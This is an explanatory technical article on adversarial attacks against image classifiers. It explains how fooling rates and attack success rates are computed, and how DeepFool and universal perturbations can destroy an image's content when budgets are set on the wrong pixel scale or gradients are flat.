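# Adversarial images that fool a classifier by destroying the picture, and how to measure whether the content survives

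## What an attack's fooling rate counts

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. ImageNet, the collection of photographs used in much of this research, has 1,000 labels, among them "arctic fox", "mixing bowl" and "viaduct". An adversarial attack alters a picture to make the classifier return a wrong label, and researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which a network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence after an attack added a pattern of noise. The noise was so faint that the illustration shows it amplified.

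Researchers commonly score an attack by its fooling rate, the share of pictures whose label changes. A high rate is striking when the pictures still look the same. But the rate rises just as much when the attack obscures a picture so badly that a person could not name its content either. Whether this happens depends on the settings, above all on how large a change the attack may make and when it stops. Attack designers did not intend this. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack that looks for small label-changing alterations. The inventors of the universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to change the label of most images it is added to, call it "quasi-imperceptible". But the fooling rate counts only label changes, so it does not show whether the alteration to a given picture was in fact small.

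### Pixels, perturbations and budgets

A classifier receives a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, for red, green and blue. In an ordinary image file, each is a whole number from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (as much as possible). Many programs divide these numbers by 255 first, so that they run from 0 to 1. A change of 8 on the 0–255 scale then becomes 8/255, or about 0.031, which is why many papers write changes as fractions of 255. It helps to check which scale a paper uses, because a change of 10 is slight on the 0–255 scale but impossible on the 0–1 scale.

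The perturbation is the difference between the altered picture x′ and the original x, value by value: r = x′ − x. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its perturbation is also a list of 150,528 numbers. A norm turns that list into a single measure of size. Most work uses one of these two:

L2 norm: ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²)

L-infinity norm: ‖r‖∞ = the largest |rᵢ|

The L2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any one value. If an attack changes three values by 3, −4 and 0, the perturbation has an L2 norm of 5 and an L-infinity norm of 4.

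An attack's budget, written ε, is the largest norm its perturbation may have. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) allowed 10 in the L-infinity norm or 2,000 in the L2 norm. Each is roughly 4% of the average norm of an ImageNet picture, which the paper gives as about 250 for L-infinity and 50,000 for L2. Those averages only make sense if pixel values run from 0 to 255. On the 0–1 scale, the same budgets are about 0.039 and 7.8.

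The L2 figure is harder to picture because very different changes can have the same L2 norm. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 norm of 2,000 could mean that every value moves by about 5 steps out of 255, or that about twenty pixels turn from black to white while the rest stay the same. The effect also depends on the picture's size, since the same norm spread evenly over 64 by 64 pixels moves every value by about 18 steps. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) accounts for size by dividing the squared L2 norm by the number of values, which gives the mean squared error.

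*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways that attacks use norms. Some attacks fix a budget in advance and look for the most damaging perturbation within it. Minimum-norm attacks, such as DeepFool, have no fixed budget and look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. If they find no small one that works, they can in principle return a very large one. When Dong and colleagues score these attacks, they therefore replace any result whose norm exceeds the ε under test with the original image, and the attempt counts as a failure.

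In their glossary, Wiyatno and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err "despite resembling a valid input to a human". Their formal definition does not mention a human. It requires that the distance between x′ and x be less than ε and that the predicted labels differ, with the small distance standing in for the resemblance.

### Two rates and the label that neither contains

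Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to picture x, y for the true label that comes with the data set, and N for the number of pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the fooling rate of a universal perturbation as

fooling rate = (number of pictures with f(x′) ≠ f(x)) / N

The attack success rate, as Dong and colleagues define it for attacks that accept any wrong label, is

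attack success rate = (number of pictures with f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y) / (number of pictures with f(x) = y)

The fooling rate is the share of all pictures for which the attack changes the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer was right. The attack success rate covers only the pictures the classifier got right before the attack, and is the share of those that it then gets wrong. The two rates are close when the classifier is accurate, but they can differ more when it is not. In tests by Dong and colleagues, a standard ImageNet network called Inception-v3 was right on 78.0% of unaltered pictures, while one network trained to resist attacks was right on only 49.0%. The attack success rate for the second network would therefore leave out more than half of the pictures that the fooling rate includes.

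The fooling rate can also count a corrected prediction as a success for the attack. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that DeepFool, applied to a picture the model already gets wrong, may push it over the nearest boundary into the correct class. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in practice. Success rates estimated from overall accuracy, without tracking individual pictures, were 3.09 percentage points too low on average, because some wrong answers had become right under attack.

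Papers use the terms "fooling rate" and "attack success rate" inconsistently. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against radar target recognition, uses both terms for the same quantity and counts only pictures that the model classified correctly before the attack. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calculates "attack success rate" with all samples in the denominator. A reported percentage is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

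An invented example shows what the two rates do and do not measure. An attack alters ten pictures, eight of which the classifier had labeled correctly. The attack changes the classifier's label for nine of the ten and makes four of those nine pictures unreadable.

| Pictures | Label before attack | Label after attack | What a person can make out | Counted by fooling rate | Counted by attack success rate |
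|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | wrong | nothing identifiable | yes | yes |
| 5–7 | right | wrong | the original object | yes | yes |
| 8 | right | right | the original object | no | no |
| 9 | wrong | right | the original object | yes | left out |
| 10 | wrong | a different wrong label | the original object | yes | left out |

The fooling rate is 9/10, or 90%, and the attack success rate is 7/8, or 87.5%. Neither figure would change if pictures 1 to 4 had stayed clear, because neither formula uses the fourth column. If we don't count the four unreadable pictures as successes but keep the same denominators, the rates fall to 5/10 and 3/8.

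Benchmarks often report accuracy under attack instead, but it has the same gap. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attack only the pictures that the model first got right, and show that accuracy under attack then equals the accuracy on clean pictures times one minus the attack success rate. Here that is 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.1, or one picture in ten.

Neither the fooling rate nor the attack success rate uses the human label, meaning the class that people assign to the altered image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues review definitions of success that differ in what they compare the new prediction f(x′) with. They write c(x) for the true label of a picture, which may reflect how a human would classify it. The fooling rate compares f(x′) with f(x), the prediction for the original, while the attack success rate compares it with c(x), the original's true label. A third definition compares f(x′) with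 c(x′), the true label of the altered picture, which could be the human label.

They note that the three nearly coincide in practice. Accurate classifiers mostly have f(x) = c(x), and small perturbations almost never change the true label, so c(x′) = c(x). They call this second claim the proximity assumption. It seems safe for the tiny distortions they report, with mean squared errors typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ on the 0–1 scale. But it covers only small changes, and a fooling rate does not guarantee that the changes were small.

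The assumption that an altered picture keeps its original label can fail in two ways. The picture may now look like something else. If an attack redraws a handwritten 3 until everybody reads it as an 8, and the classifier answers "8", this counts as a success in both rates although the classifier is right. Or the picture may be so damaged that it looks like nothing in particular and people can no longer identify its original content. Then its true label, c(x′), has no sensible value, whereas the formal set-up presupposes that every input has exactly one true label. Either kind is an invalid adversarial example because the picture no longer fits its original label.

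Some researchers do check whether the content survives. Zimmerli and colleagues used attacks with no limit on the size of the change, such as geometric patterns laid over the photograph. Because they could not cite a small norm as evidence that the content survived, they asked six people to sort masked pictures into ten classes. Average accuracy stayed above 93% even under the heaviest mask tested. Six people is a small panel and ten distinct classes make an easy task, but the result still supports the claim that people could read the pictures, which a success rate cannot do.

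### Which wrong label?

The best-developed criticism of the fooling rate is that it also ignores what the label changes to. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) make this point in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*. About 12% of ImageNet's classes are dogs, and many users could tolerate a classifier that confuses one breed with another. Failing to recognise a stop sign on a highway is more serious, but the fooling rate gives both errors the same weight. In one of the paper's examples, DeepFool changes the label "mixing bowl" to "eggnog", a drink usually photographed in a bowl-like container, while other attacks on the same picture produce labels as remote as "wool" and "viaduct".

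They propose three measures to go with the rate:

- FR@K, the fooling rate at rank K. A classifier ranks all its labels by confidence, and an attack counts as successful only if it pushes the original label out of the top K. With K = 1 this is the ordinary fooling rate.
- QI-Wup, which counts a change only if the old and new labels are far enough apart in meaning. The distance comes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy.
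- QI-Vis, which counts a change only if the two labels are visually dissimilar. The similarity comes from the network itself: each class has a set of weights in the final layer, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between the two sets.

For the last two, Mopuri and colleagues set the thresholds so that about 95% of pairs of ImageNet labels count as dissimilar. In effect, they exclude only confusions between very similar labels.

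They then ran seven attacks on four networks, using 10,000 pictures that the networks had classified correctly, so the fooling rate equals the attack success rate. DeepFool never pushed the original label below third place, and almost always just swapped the top two labels. The area under its FR@K curve was 0.02 on all four networks, where 1 would mean that the attack always drove the original label out of every top K tested. Projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, scored between 0.68 and 0.83. Universal perturbations scored between 0.28 and 0.40 and caused more confusion in meaning than DeepFool, since they tend to send most pictures to a small set of favoured labels. On GoogLeNet, the labels given to 50,000 perturbed pictures covered only 17% of the classes.

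The fooling rate hides these real differences. But the three measures, like the fooling rate, compare one output of the classifier with another and can be computed without looking at the altered picture. Even the "visual" similarity in QI-Vis is a relation between weights. An attack that ruins the picture is therefore likely to do well on all three, since the network is unlikely to keep "mixing bowl" near the top of its ranking when the bowl is ruined.

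In supplementary tests, Mopuri and colleagues varied the learning rate (step size) of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which balances the size of the perturbation against its effect without a hard limit on its size. All three measures improved as the learning rate went up, but the researchers noticed large distortion in the images beyond a rate of 0.1, so they settled on 0.1. The comparison stayed fair because of this human judgement about the pictures, which none of the scores include.

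### Three meanings of "overfitted"

"Overfitted" is not a standard term for an image that has lost its content because the attack fitted it so closely to the classifier's weaknesses. People who work on attacks may take the word to mean something else.

Attackers often compute a perturbation on a network they have, the source model, and hope it will transfer to one they don't. In one possible sense, an adversarial example is overfitted if it exploits quirks of its source model that other models lack. For example, the universal perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on GoogLeNet changed 78.9% of labels on that network and between 39.2% and 46.2% on five others. A picture can be overfitted in this sense without looking any different.

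An attack may also have kept optimising long after the label changed. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, call the result "over-optimized". A network first computes a raw score for every class, and a function called softmax then converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1. Because computers store a limited number of decimals, the top confidence reaches exactly 1 and stays there however much further the raw score climbs. In their example, an attack altered a photograph of an arctic fox until the network labelled it "radio" with confidence 1. They made three versions, with raw scores of about 100, 500 and 4,000. The highest raw score the same network gave any genuine image in ImageNet's validation set was about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23.

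Further optimisation did not tie these examples to their source model. In a variant that pushed two wrong classes at once, the share of examples that also fooled a second network kept rising as optimisation went on, whereas overfitting to the source would be expected to lower it. We also can't tell from an extreme raw score what the picture looks like. Ozbulak and colleagues ignored the norm and visibility of their perturbations to save computing time, and they remark that an attack that limited the distance would reach the same activations with a subtler change. Such examples may even be the easy ones to catch, since *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) proposes to detect them simply by their abnormally high raw scores.

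Here, an overfitted adversarial example is an image that an attack has altered so heavily to change the model's answer that its content is lost. The test is whether people can still identify the content, which transfer to other models and raw scores don't measure.

Neural networks can give confident labels to pictures that mean nothing to people. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used evolutionary algorithms and gradient methods to produce such pictures, which they named "fooling images". Networks labelled them with 99.99% confidence and could label white-noise static as a lion. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) distinguishes these from adversarial examples, which it describes as natural images with small changes that leave them recognisable. *SPOOF* (2025) repeated the 2014 experiments on modern networks and found that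 the effect persists.

An attack can alter a photograph so much that nobody could label it. If the photograph's label in the data set is "arctic fox" and the classifier returns "radio", the fooling rate still goes up. Researchers disagree about whether that is a successful attack.

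## How DeepFool and universal perturbations can wipe out an image

DeepFool and universal perturbations usually change an image only slightly. DeepFool's changes stay small only if the classifier's scores vary noticeably with small changes to the image, and a universal perturbation stays small only if its size limit is in the same units as the pixel values.

### DeepFool step by step

Take a classifier with two classes and a single score, s(x) = w·x + b, which answers "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The pictures with a score of exactly zero form a flat boundary between the classes. The shortest route to that boundary meets it at a right angle and has the length

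distance to the boundary = |s(x)| / ‖w‖₂

Here w is the gradient of the score, which lists how fast the score rises with each pixel value. If the score is 6 and moving in the best direction lowers it by 3 per unit of L2 length, the boundary is 2 units away.

In the DeepFool paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues extend this to neural networks, which have many classes and curved boundaries. DeepFool treats the network as linear in the neighbourhood of the current picture and works in rounds:

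1. Compute the score of every class for the current picture, and the gradient of each score.
2. For every class k other than the original one, estimate the distance to the boundary with that class: the gap between the two scores, divided by the L2 norm of the difference between their gradients.
3. Take the class with the smallest estimated distance, and move the picture by that distance in the direction of the gradient difference.
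4. Check the label. If it is still the original one, start again from the moved picture. Otherwise stop.

DeepFool's perturbation is the sum of all its steps. Because the steps often end on the decision boundary, DeepFool multiplies the total by 1.02 to push the image across.

DeepFool points out that, with two classes, its procedure is Newton's method, the standard way to find where a curve crosses zero by following its tangent. It also warns that the procedure is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation that would fool the classifier. A variant for the L-infinity norm divides the score gap by the sum of the absolute gradient differences and moves every pixel value by the result.

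DeepFool doesn't limit the size of its perturbation. This does no harm when the classifier is linear, because the step it computes is the shortest one that reaches the decision boundary. With a neural network, DeepFool computes the step from a linear approximation, so the step's accuracy depends on how closely that approximation matches the network.

### How far DeepFool usually moves a picture

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the L2 norm of each perturbation by the L2 norm of its picture and averaged this ratio over the test pictures. For comparison, they used the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value up or down by the same ε in a single step. They chose the smallest ε that made the network misclassify 90% of the pictures.

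| Network | Pictures | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected network | MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs) | 0.023 | 0.12 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. The GoogLeNet figure is tiny in pixel terms. ImageNet pictures have an average norm of about 50,000 on the 0–255 scale, so the figure corresponds to a perturbation with a norm of about 95. If the change is spread evenly, each value moves by about a quarter of one step on that scale.

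On the digits, however, DeepFool's perturbations for LeNet had on average one fifth the norm of the image, and the fast gradient sign method's had the same norm as the image. On some data sets, the fast gradient sign method could not fool the network on every image, even with a very large ε.

Yu, Dong and Chen (2018), in *ASP*, independently compared the same kinds of attack on MNIST. Their "perturbation degree" is the total change in pixel values divided by the sum of the picture's pixel values. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the fast gradient sign method, which they call FGM, in small steps.

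| | FGM | BIM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 92.4% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Share of pixels changed | 71.85% | 63.78% | 65.92% |
| Perturbation degree | 20.63% | 13.64% | 3.41% |

BIM and DeepFool have practically the same success rate and change about the same number of pixels, but BIM changes the picture four times as much. FGM changes it most and succeeds least often. Yu and colleagues attribute these differences to where the perturbation falls. Only 5.6% of FGM's perturbation fell on the 50 pixels to which the network was most sensitive, compared with 10.1% for BIM and 17.9% for DeepFool. The comparison covers one easy data set, and part of the distortion from FGM and BIM reflects the experimenter's choice of ε. Still, the result agrees with the original paper, and on an ordinary network DeepFool is about the least likely of these attacks to ruin a picture.

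The DeepFool paper also contains an early warning about large changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained networks on attacked pictures to make them more resistant. Training on DeepFool's pictures raised the robustness of the MNIST networks by about 50%. Training on fast gradient sign pictures could lower robustness, and it raised the test error of the Network in Network model on CIFAR-10 from 11.5% to 21.2%.

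The DeepFool paper suggests that the second set of perturbations may have been too big. To test this, it multiplies DeepFool's own perturbations by 2 and by 3 before training, and the benefit shrinks. In one illustration, the network labels a handwritten "1" as "7" after the attack, and as the multiplier grows, the digit starts to look like a 7. The adversarial example is then invalid because the digit is changing, but the image isn't destroyed, since a person can still read it as a digit.

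### Why a flat classifier produces a huge step

DeepFool's step size is a score gap divided by the norm of a gradient difference, so the step becomes very large when that norm is close to zero.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. On the 0–1 scale, neither its L2 norm nor the L2 distance between two such pictures can exceed √3,072, or about 55.4. Suppose the nearest rival class scores 8 below the original class.

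- If the gradient difference has a norm of 16, the step is 8/16 = 0.5. Spread evenly, it moves each value by 0.009, or a little over 2/255. Few people would notice.
- If the norm is 0.16, the step is 8/0.16 = 50. Spread evenly, it moves each value by about 0.90, or 230/255.

The second step would leave most values outside the range a screen can show, so a program has to clip them back to between 0 and 1. Clipping doesn't preserve the content, because any value the step raises by 0.90 ends between 0.90 and 1, and any value it lowers by 0.90 ends between 0 and 0.10. The result is a nearly two-tone pattern that shows the direction of each change and very little of the photograph.

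Real gradients are uneven, which reduces the damage somewhat. If most of the step falls on a few hundred values, clipping cuts those off at black or white, and the rest of the picture may stay readable.

After such a jump, the input is unlike anything in the network's training data, and the predicted label has quite likely changed. If it has, the loop ends and the attempt counts as a success. Capping the number of rounds doesn't prevent this, because a single round is enough to destroy the image.

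DeepFool takes a large step only when the gradient is small relative to the score gap. Dividing all of a network's raw scores by 100 shrinks both the gap and the gradient a hundredfold, so the step stays the same. The step grows when the scores flatten out while the gap between them remains.

Saturated softmax confidences are the simplest case. DeepFool accepts any differentiable scores, so a user can feed it the raw scores or the confidences that softmax computes from them. The predicted label is the same either way, but the step is not. With two classes and a raw-score gap g, the confidences differ by tanh(g/2). Dividing this by the norm of its own gradient gives

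step computed from confidences = sinh(g) / ‖∇g‖₂, where sinh(g) = (eᵍ − e⁻ᵍ)/2

step computed from raw scores = g / ‖∇g‖₂

For a gradient norm of 16, as in the harmless case above, the two compare as follows.

| Raw-score gap | Confidence in the original label | Step from raw scores | Step from confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.125 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.375 | 12.6 |
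| 8 | 99.97% | 0.5 | 93 |

A step of 93 is longer than the distance from an all-black picture to an all-white one. The network, the photograph and the true boundary are the same in both columns. Only the straight-line estimate is wrong, because it extends an almost flat curve until it reaches zero. Networks are often this confident about ordinary photographs, so the last row is realistic. If rounding makes the gradient exactly zero, the division is undefined.

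Some defences also flatten a network's output around ordinary pictures, on purpose or by accident, while leaving the nearby boundaries where they were. This is called gradient masking, and it makes gradients of little use to an attacker. An attack with a fixed budget then tends to fail, so the defence looks strong. DeepFool can instead fail by returning a huge perturbation that does change the label. A defender who looks at the average size of DeepFool's perturbations would then mistake the flat output for robustness.

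Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe no runaway step and don't discuss small gradients, but their averages limit how often this can happen. For GoogLeNet on the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, the average relative size of a perturbation is 0.0019. Because a perturbation can't have a negative length, at most 0.19% of the pictures (95) can have one at least as long as the picture itself, and at most 1.9% can have one at least a tenth as long.

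By the same reasoning, a perturbation of 50, as in the worked example, can occur for at most about 2.6% of the CIFAR-10 pictures with the Network in Network model, since it is at least 0.9 times as long as any picture of that size. For LeNet on MNIST, where the average is 0.20, the ceiling is 20%, which rules out very little. These figures all come from undefended networks, so they don't apply to a defended network or to a program that feeds DeepFool saturated confidences.

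Descriptions of DeepFool tend to leave out the condition under which an input keeps its content. *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (Munilla and Khammas, 2026), which uses DeepFool on records of network traffic, presents it as an attack that changes an input without losing the meaning of the original data. That is usually true for photographs, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee it.

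Researchers can easily guard against perturbations that wipe out the image. They can discard any result whose perturbation exceeds a stated limit, as Dong and colleagues do in their benchmark, and report the largest perturbations alongside the average.

### How a universal perturbation grows

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited the size of universal perturbations when they introduced them. They looked for a single pattern v whose norm is at most ξ and that changes the network's label on at least a chosen share, 1 − δ, of pictures.

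The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training pictures one at a time. It skips any picture whose label already changes when v is added. For each of the others, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that pushes the picture, with v already added, over a boundary. It adds this change to v and projects the sum back to within the radius ξ. For the L-infinity norm, projection sets any value of v above ξ to ξ and any value below −ξ to −ξ. For the L2 norm, it shrinks the whole pattern by a common factor until its length is ξ. After each pass through the pictures, the algorithm measures the fooling rate, and it stops when the target is met.

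The projection also limits DeepFool's runaway steps. If a flat region of the network produces an enormous extra change, the next line of the algorithm cuts it down to ξ. The update may be useless, but this radius protects the picture. The researchers say they are looking for a universal perturbation with a sufficiently small norm, not the smallest one.

They computed v from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures, about ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 validation pictures, which the algorithm had not used. The fooling rates were as follows.

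| Network | Radius 10, L-infinity | Radius 2,000, L2 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

Even a pattern computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. When the algorithm visited the pictures in different orders, it produced clearly different patterns, all within the radius, so a network has many universal perturbations.

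"Universal adversarial perturbations" supports its claim that the perturbation is nearly invisible in two ways. It uses radii far below the norm of a typical picture, and it shows twelve perturbed photographs, eight from ImageNet and four from a phone camera, describing the change as quasi-imperceptible in most cases. A limit of 10 out of 255 makes this believable for ordinary photographs, but twelve examples can't establish whether it holds across 50,000 pictures, some of which are dark or faint.

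In later attacks, universal patterns with similar effects on accuracy can differ greatly in size. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) searches for universal patterns with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate patterns and breeds new ones from the most successful. The resulting pattern lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%, with a mean squared error below 50 on the 0–255 scale. An earlier evolutionary attack, which the paper uses for comparison, lowered accuracy to 44.6% with a mean squared error of 393.59.

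Based on the square root of the mean squared error, the newer pattern typically moves a value by about 7 steps or less, and the older one by about 20. The original universal perturbations were limited to a radius of 10, which caps the mean squared error at 100, so the older attack went well past that limit. Measured by accuracy alone, the older attack is only slightly weaker than the newer one.

Wang and colleagues also found that their search favoured large patterns. At first they carried the best candidate of each generation over to the next, a common practice in genetic algorithms. A large random pattern from the first generation then stayed on top for the whole run because its smaller offspring could not outscore it. The score penalised size, but not enough to displace the pattern. The norm came down only after they made every candidate requalify in each generation.

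### A radius of 10 on the wrong scale

An L∞ radius of 10 has no effect on pictures scaled to 0–1, because no value can change by more than 1. An L2 radius of 2,000 has no effect either, because the largest possible L2 change to a 224 by 224 RGB picture is about 388. In a footnote to *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues give the L∞ radius for this scale as 10/255.

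Many networks use a third scale. According to Wang and colleagues, the usual preparation for ImageNet networks in PyTorch, a common programming library, is to subtract a fixed mean from each colour channel and divide by a fixed standard deviation of roughly 0.22 to 0.23. Values then run from about −2.1 to 2.6, so a radius of 10 again does not limit the perturbation.

A scaling error can also make the attack look weaker than it is. If someone applies the 10/255 limit directly to the prepared values, the original picture can change by only about 2/255.

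A program with an empty radius still runs and returns a fooling rate. The damage to the pictures depends on how large v grows before the algorithm stops. This can be roughly estimated by assuming 1,000 updates, each as long as DeepFool's average perturbation on GoogLeNet, which is about 0.37 on the 0–1 scale. If the updates all point in unrelated directions, v has a length of about 12, or about 8/255 per value, which is within the intended limit. If they all point the same way, v reaches about 370, close to the maximum of 388, and nothing is left of any photograph. Real updates fall between these two cases.

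The algorithm stops once it reaches its target fooling rate, which may happen while v is still small if the network is fragile. It keeps adding to v if the network is resistant, so images are most likely to be destroyed on the networks that are hardest to fool.

The default settings in common software may lead users to make this mistake. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is an open-source library of attacks and defences. In June 2026, the documentation for its *art.attacks.evasion* module listed these defaults.

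| Attack | Default limit | Meaning on 0–1 pixels | Meaning on 0–255 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | 10.0 (L-infinity) | no limit | 4% of the range |
| Targeted universal perturbation | 10.0 (L-infinity) | no limit | 4% of the range |
| Fast gradient method | 0.3 (L-infinity) | 30% of the range | 0.1% of the range |
| AutoAttack | 0.3 (L-infinity) | 30% of the range | 0.1% of the range |
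| Square Attack | 0.3 (L-infinity) | 30% of the range | 0.1% of the range |
| DeepFool | none | no limit | no limit |

The default limits assume different pixel scales. The value of 10 matches the original paper and makes sense for pixels from 0 to 255, while 0.3 only makes sense for pixels from 0 to 1. A user who loads pictures on the 0–1 scale and runs several attacks with default settings will get a generous limit for three of them and no effective limit for the universal perturbation.

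The entry for the universal perturbation describes the setting as "Attack step size (input variation)" and gives no pixel scale. The entry for the targeted version, which aims at one chosen label, explains that a larger value makes the perturbation more noticeable, but also gives no scale. A user could therefore follow the documentation and still make the error, although the default matches the published method.

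By default, DeepFool in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox runs for at most 100 rounds, uses an overshoot of one millionth (the original paper used 2%), and computes gradients for only the ten most likely classes. None of these settings limits the size of a step. DeepFool's documentation specifies "a trained classifier" but not whether it should output raw scores or confidences, whereas the documentation for SimBA, another attack in the same module, specifies probabilities. These settings don't prove that the failure will occur, because the library's code could still prevent runaway steps, for example by adding a small constant to the divisor.

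After a run, the user can read the universal perturbation's fooling rate and the pattern v from the attack object, but has to compute the pattern's size. One line of code that prints the largest absolute value of v next to the largest pixel value in the data would reveal a radius too large to limit the perturbation.

We can't tell from this how many published results contain destroyed images. The figures from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues measure label changes and distortion sizes, not how many attacked pictures people could no longer identify.

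### What the network responds to and what people can make out

Even within a correct radius, a universal perturbation can wipe out a picture's influence on a network's output. Zhang and colleagues studied this using all of a network's raw scores, one for each class, and not just the highest. They computed the scores for a photograph alone, for a perturbation alone and for their sum. Then they measured how closely the scores for the sum followed those for each part, using the correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no linear relation.

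The first test of the method used 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those it was the photograph with the higher correlation. The correlation is therefore a reasonable guide to which part of a sum dominates the network's label.

In their worked example on VGG-19, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale left a correlation of 0.91 between the scores of the noisy photograph and those of the original. They then added a universal perturbation that steers pictures towards the label "sea lion" and changes no value by more than 10/255, less than half the noise's standard deviation. The correlation with the original's scores fell to nearly zero, and the scores followed those of the perturbation instead. An untargeted universal perturbation also outweighed the photograph,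 though by less. With perturbations made for one particular picture, the photograph remained the stronger influence.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the universal perturbation carries the features and the photograph acts as noise. They tested this by computing targeted perturbations from unrelated photographs, since the attacker's choice of photographs should hardly matter if they are only noise.

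Perturbations made from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, worked about as well as those made from ImageNet's own training pictures. On VGG-16, averaged over eight target labels, the COCO perturbations sent 75.1% of test pictures to the intended label, compared with 75.0% for the ImageNet ones. Plain white pictures and random noise worked less well, so the substitute pictures have to resemble real photographs to some degree.

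People looking at the same attacked pictures still see the photograph. Zhang and colleagues remark, with examples, that the image is visually dominant even though the perturbation dominates the network's output. Their observation is about pictures within a small radius, and they did not test it on viewers. Still, it means a researcher can't use a network's response to decide whether an image is destroyed, because the scores may contain almost no trace of a photograph that anybody could name at a glance.

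In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue that perturbations contain features people can recognize, and that untargeted attacks largely work by masking. On this view, the perturbation is a faint negative of the object in the picture. Adding it lowers the contrast of the features that the correct label depends on, such as the outline of a shark. Targeted attacks more often add features of another class, which the researchers call generation. These added features could mislead people as well.

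The negative is hard to see in a single perturbation because it is noisy and incomplete. To bring it out, Menn and colleagues took 200 ImageNet pictures from 20 classes, attacked ten slightly noisy copies of each on 270 networks, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations for each picture. Shapes like the original objects appeared in the averages.

Their human test used the averages from BIM. They split the 200 perturbations into four groups, and twelve people labelled each group by choosing from the 20 classes. After they removed the best and worst scores in each group, the average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

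The participants saw only the perturbation, averaged and rescaled to make it visible, and the test measured whether they could recognise the object in it. High accuracy means that the perturbation resembles the object. The test did not measure whether people can still recognise the object once the perturbation is added to a picture, so the result is not evidence that attacks hide objects from people.

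The researchers did not run a human test for DeepFool because they lacked the resources. Instead, they had the network VGG-16 label DeepFool's averaged perturbations, and it labeled 38.0% of them correctly. For DeepFool perturbations from a single network, it labeled 5.0% correctly, which is chance level.

Menn and colleagues tested the averaged perturbations as attacks, keeping only the sign of each value and setting its size to 0.02 on the 0–1 scale. The averaged BIM perturbations reduced average accuracy on four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while perturbations from a single network reduced it to 63.3%. Accuracy fell to between 32.2% and 37.0% when the pattern was applied only inside the outline of the object, and to between 60.6% and 69.0% when it was applied only to the background. The larger drop from covering the object supports the masking account. In an earlier version of the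 study, *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and Lee, 2022), they show a cab that the networks classify as an ambulance after such a change, and comment that a person may not readily notice the difference.

A perturbation of 0.02 on the 0–1 scale is too small to mask a clearly visible object. If the object is brighter than its background by 0.5, darkening the object and brightening the background by 0.02 each reduces the difference only to 0.46. Removing the difference entirely would take a perturbation of 0.25, or about 64/255. A perturbation of 0.02 could erase only content that differs from its surroundings by 0.04 or less.

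An empty radius or a runaway DeepFool step allows changes of 0.25 or more. DeepFool works from a single network's gradients, and the perturbations it produced this way had no recognisable shape. Magnified a hundredfold, such a perturbation would probably cover the photograph with something like static rather than neatly erase the object.

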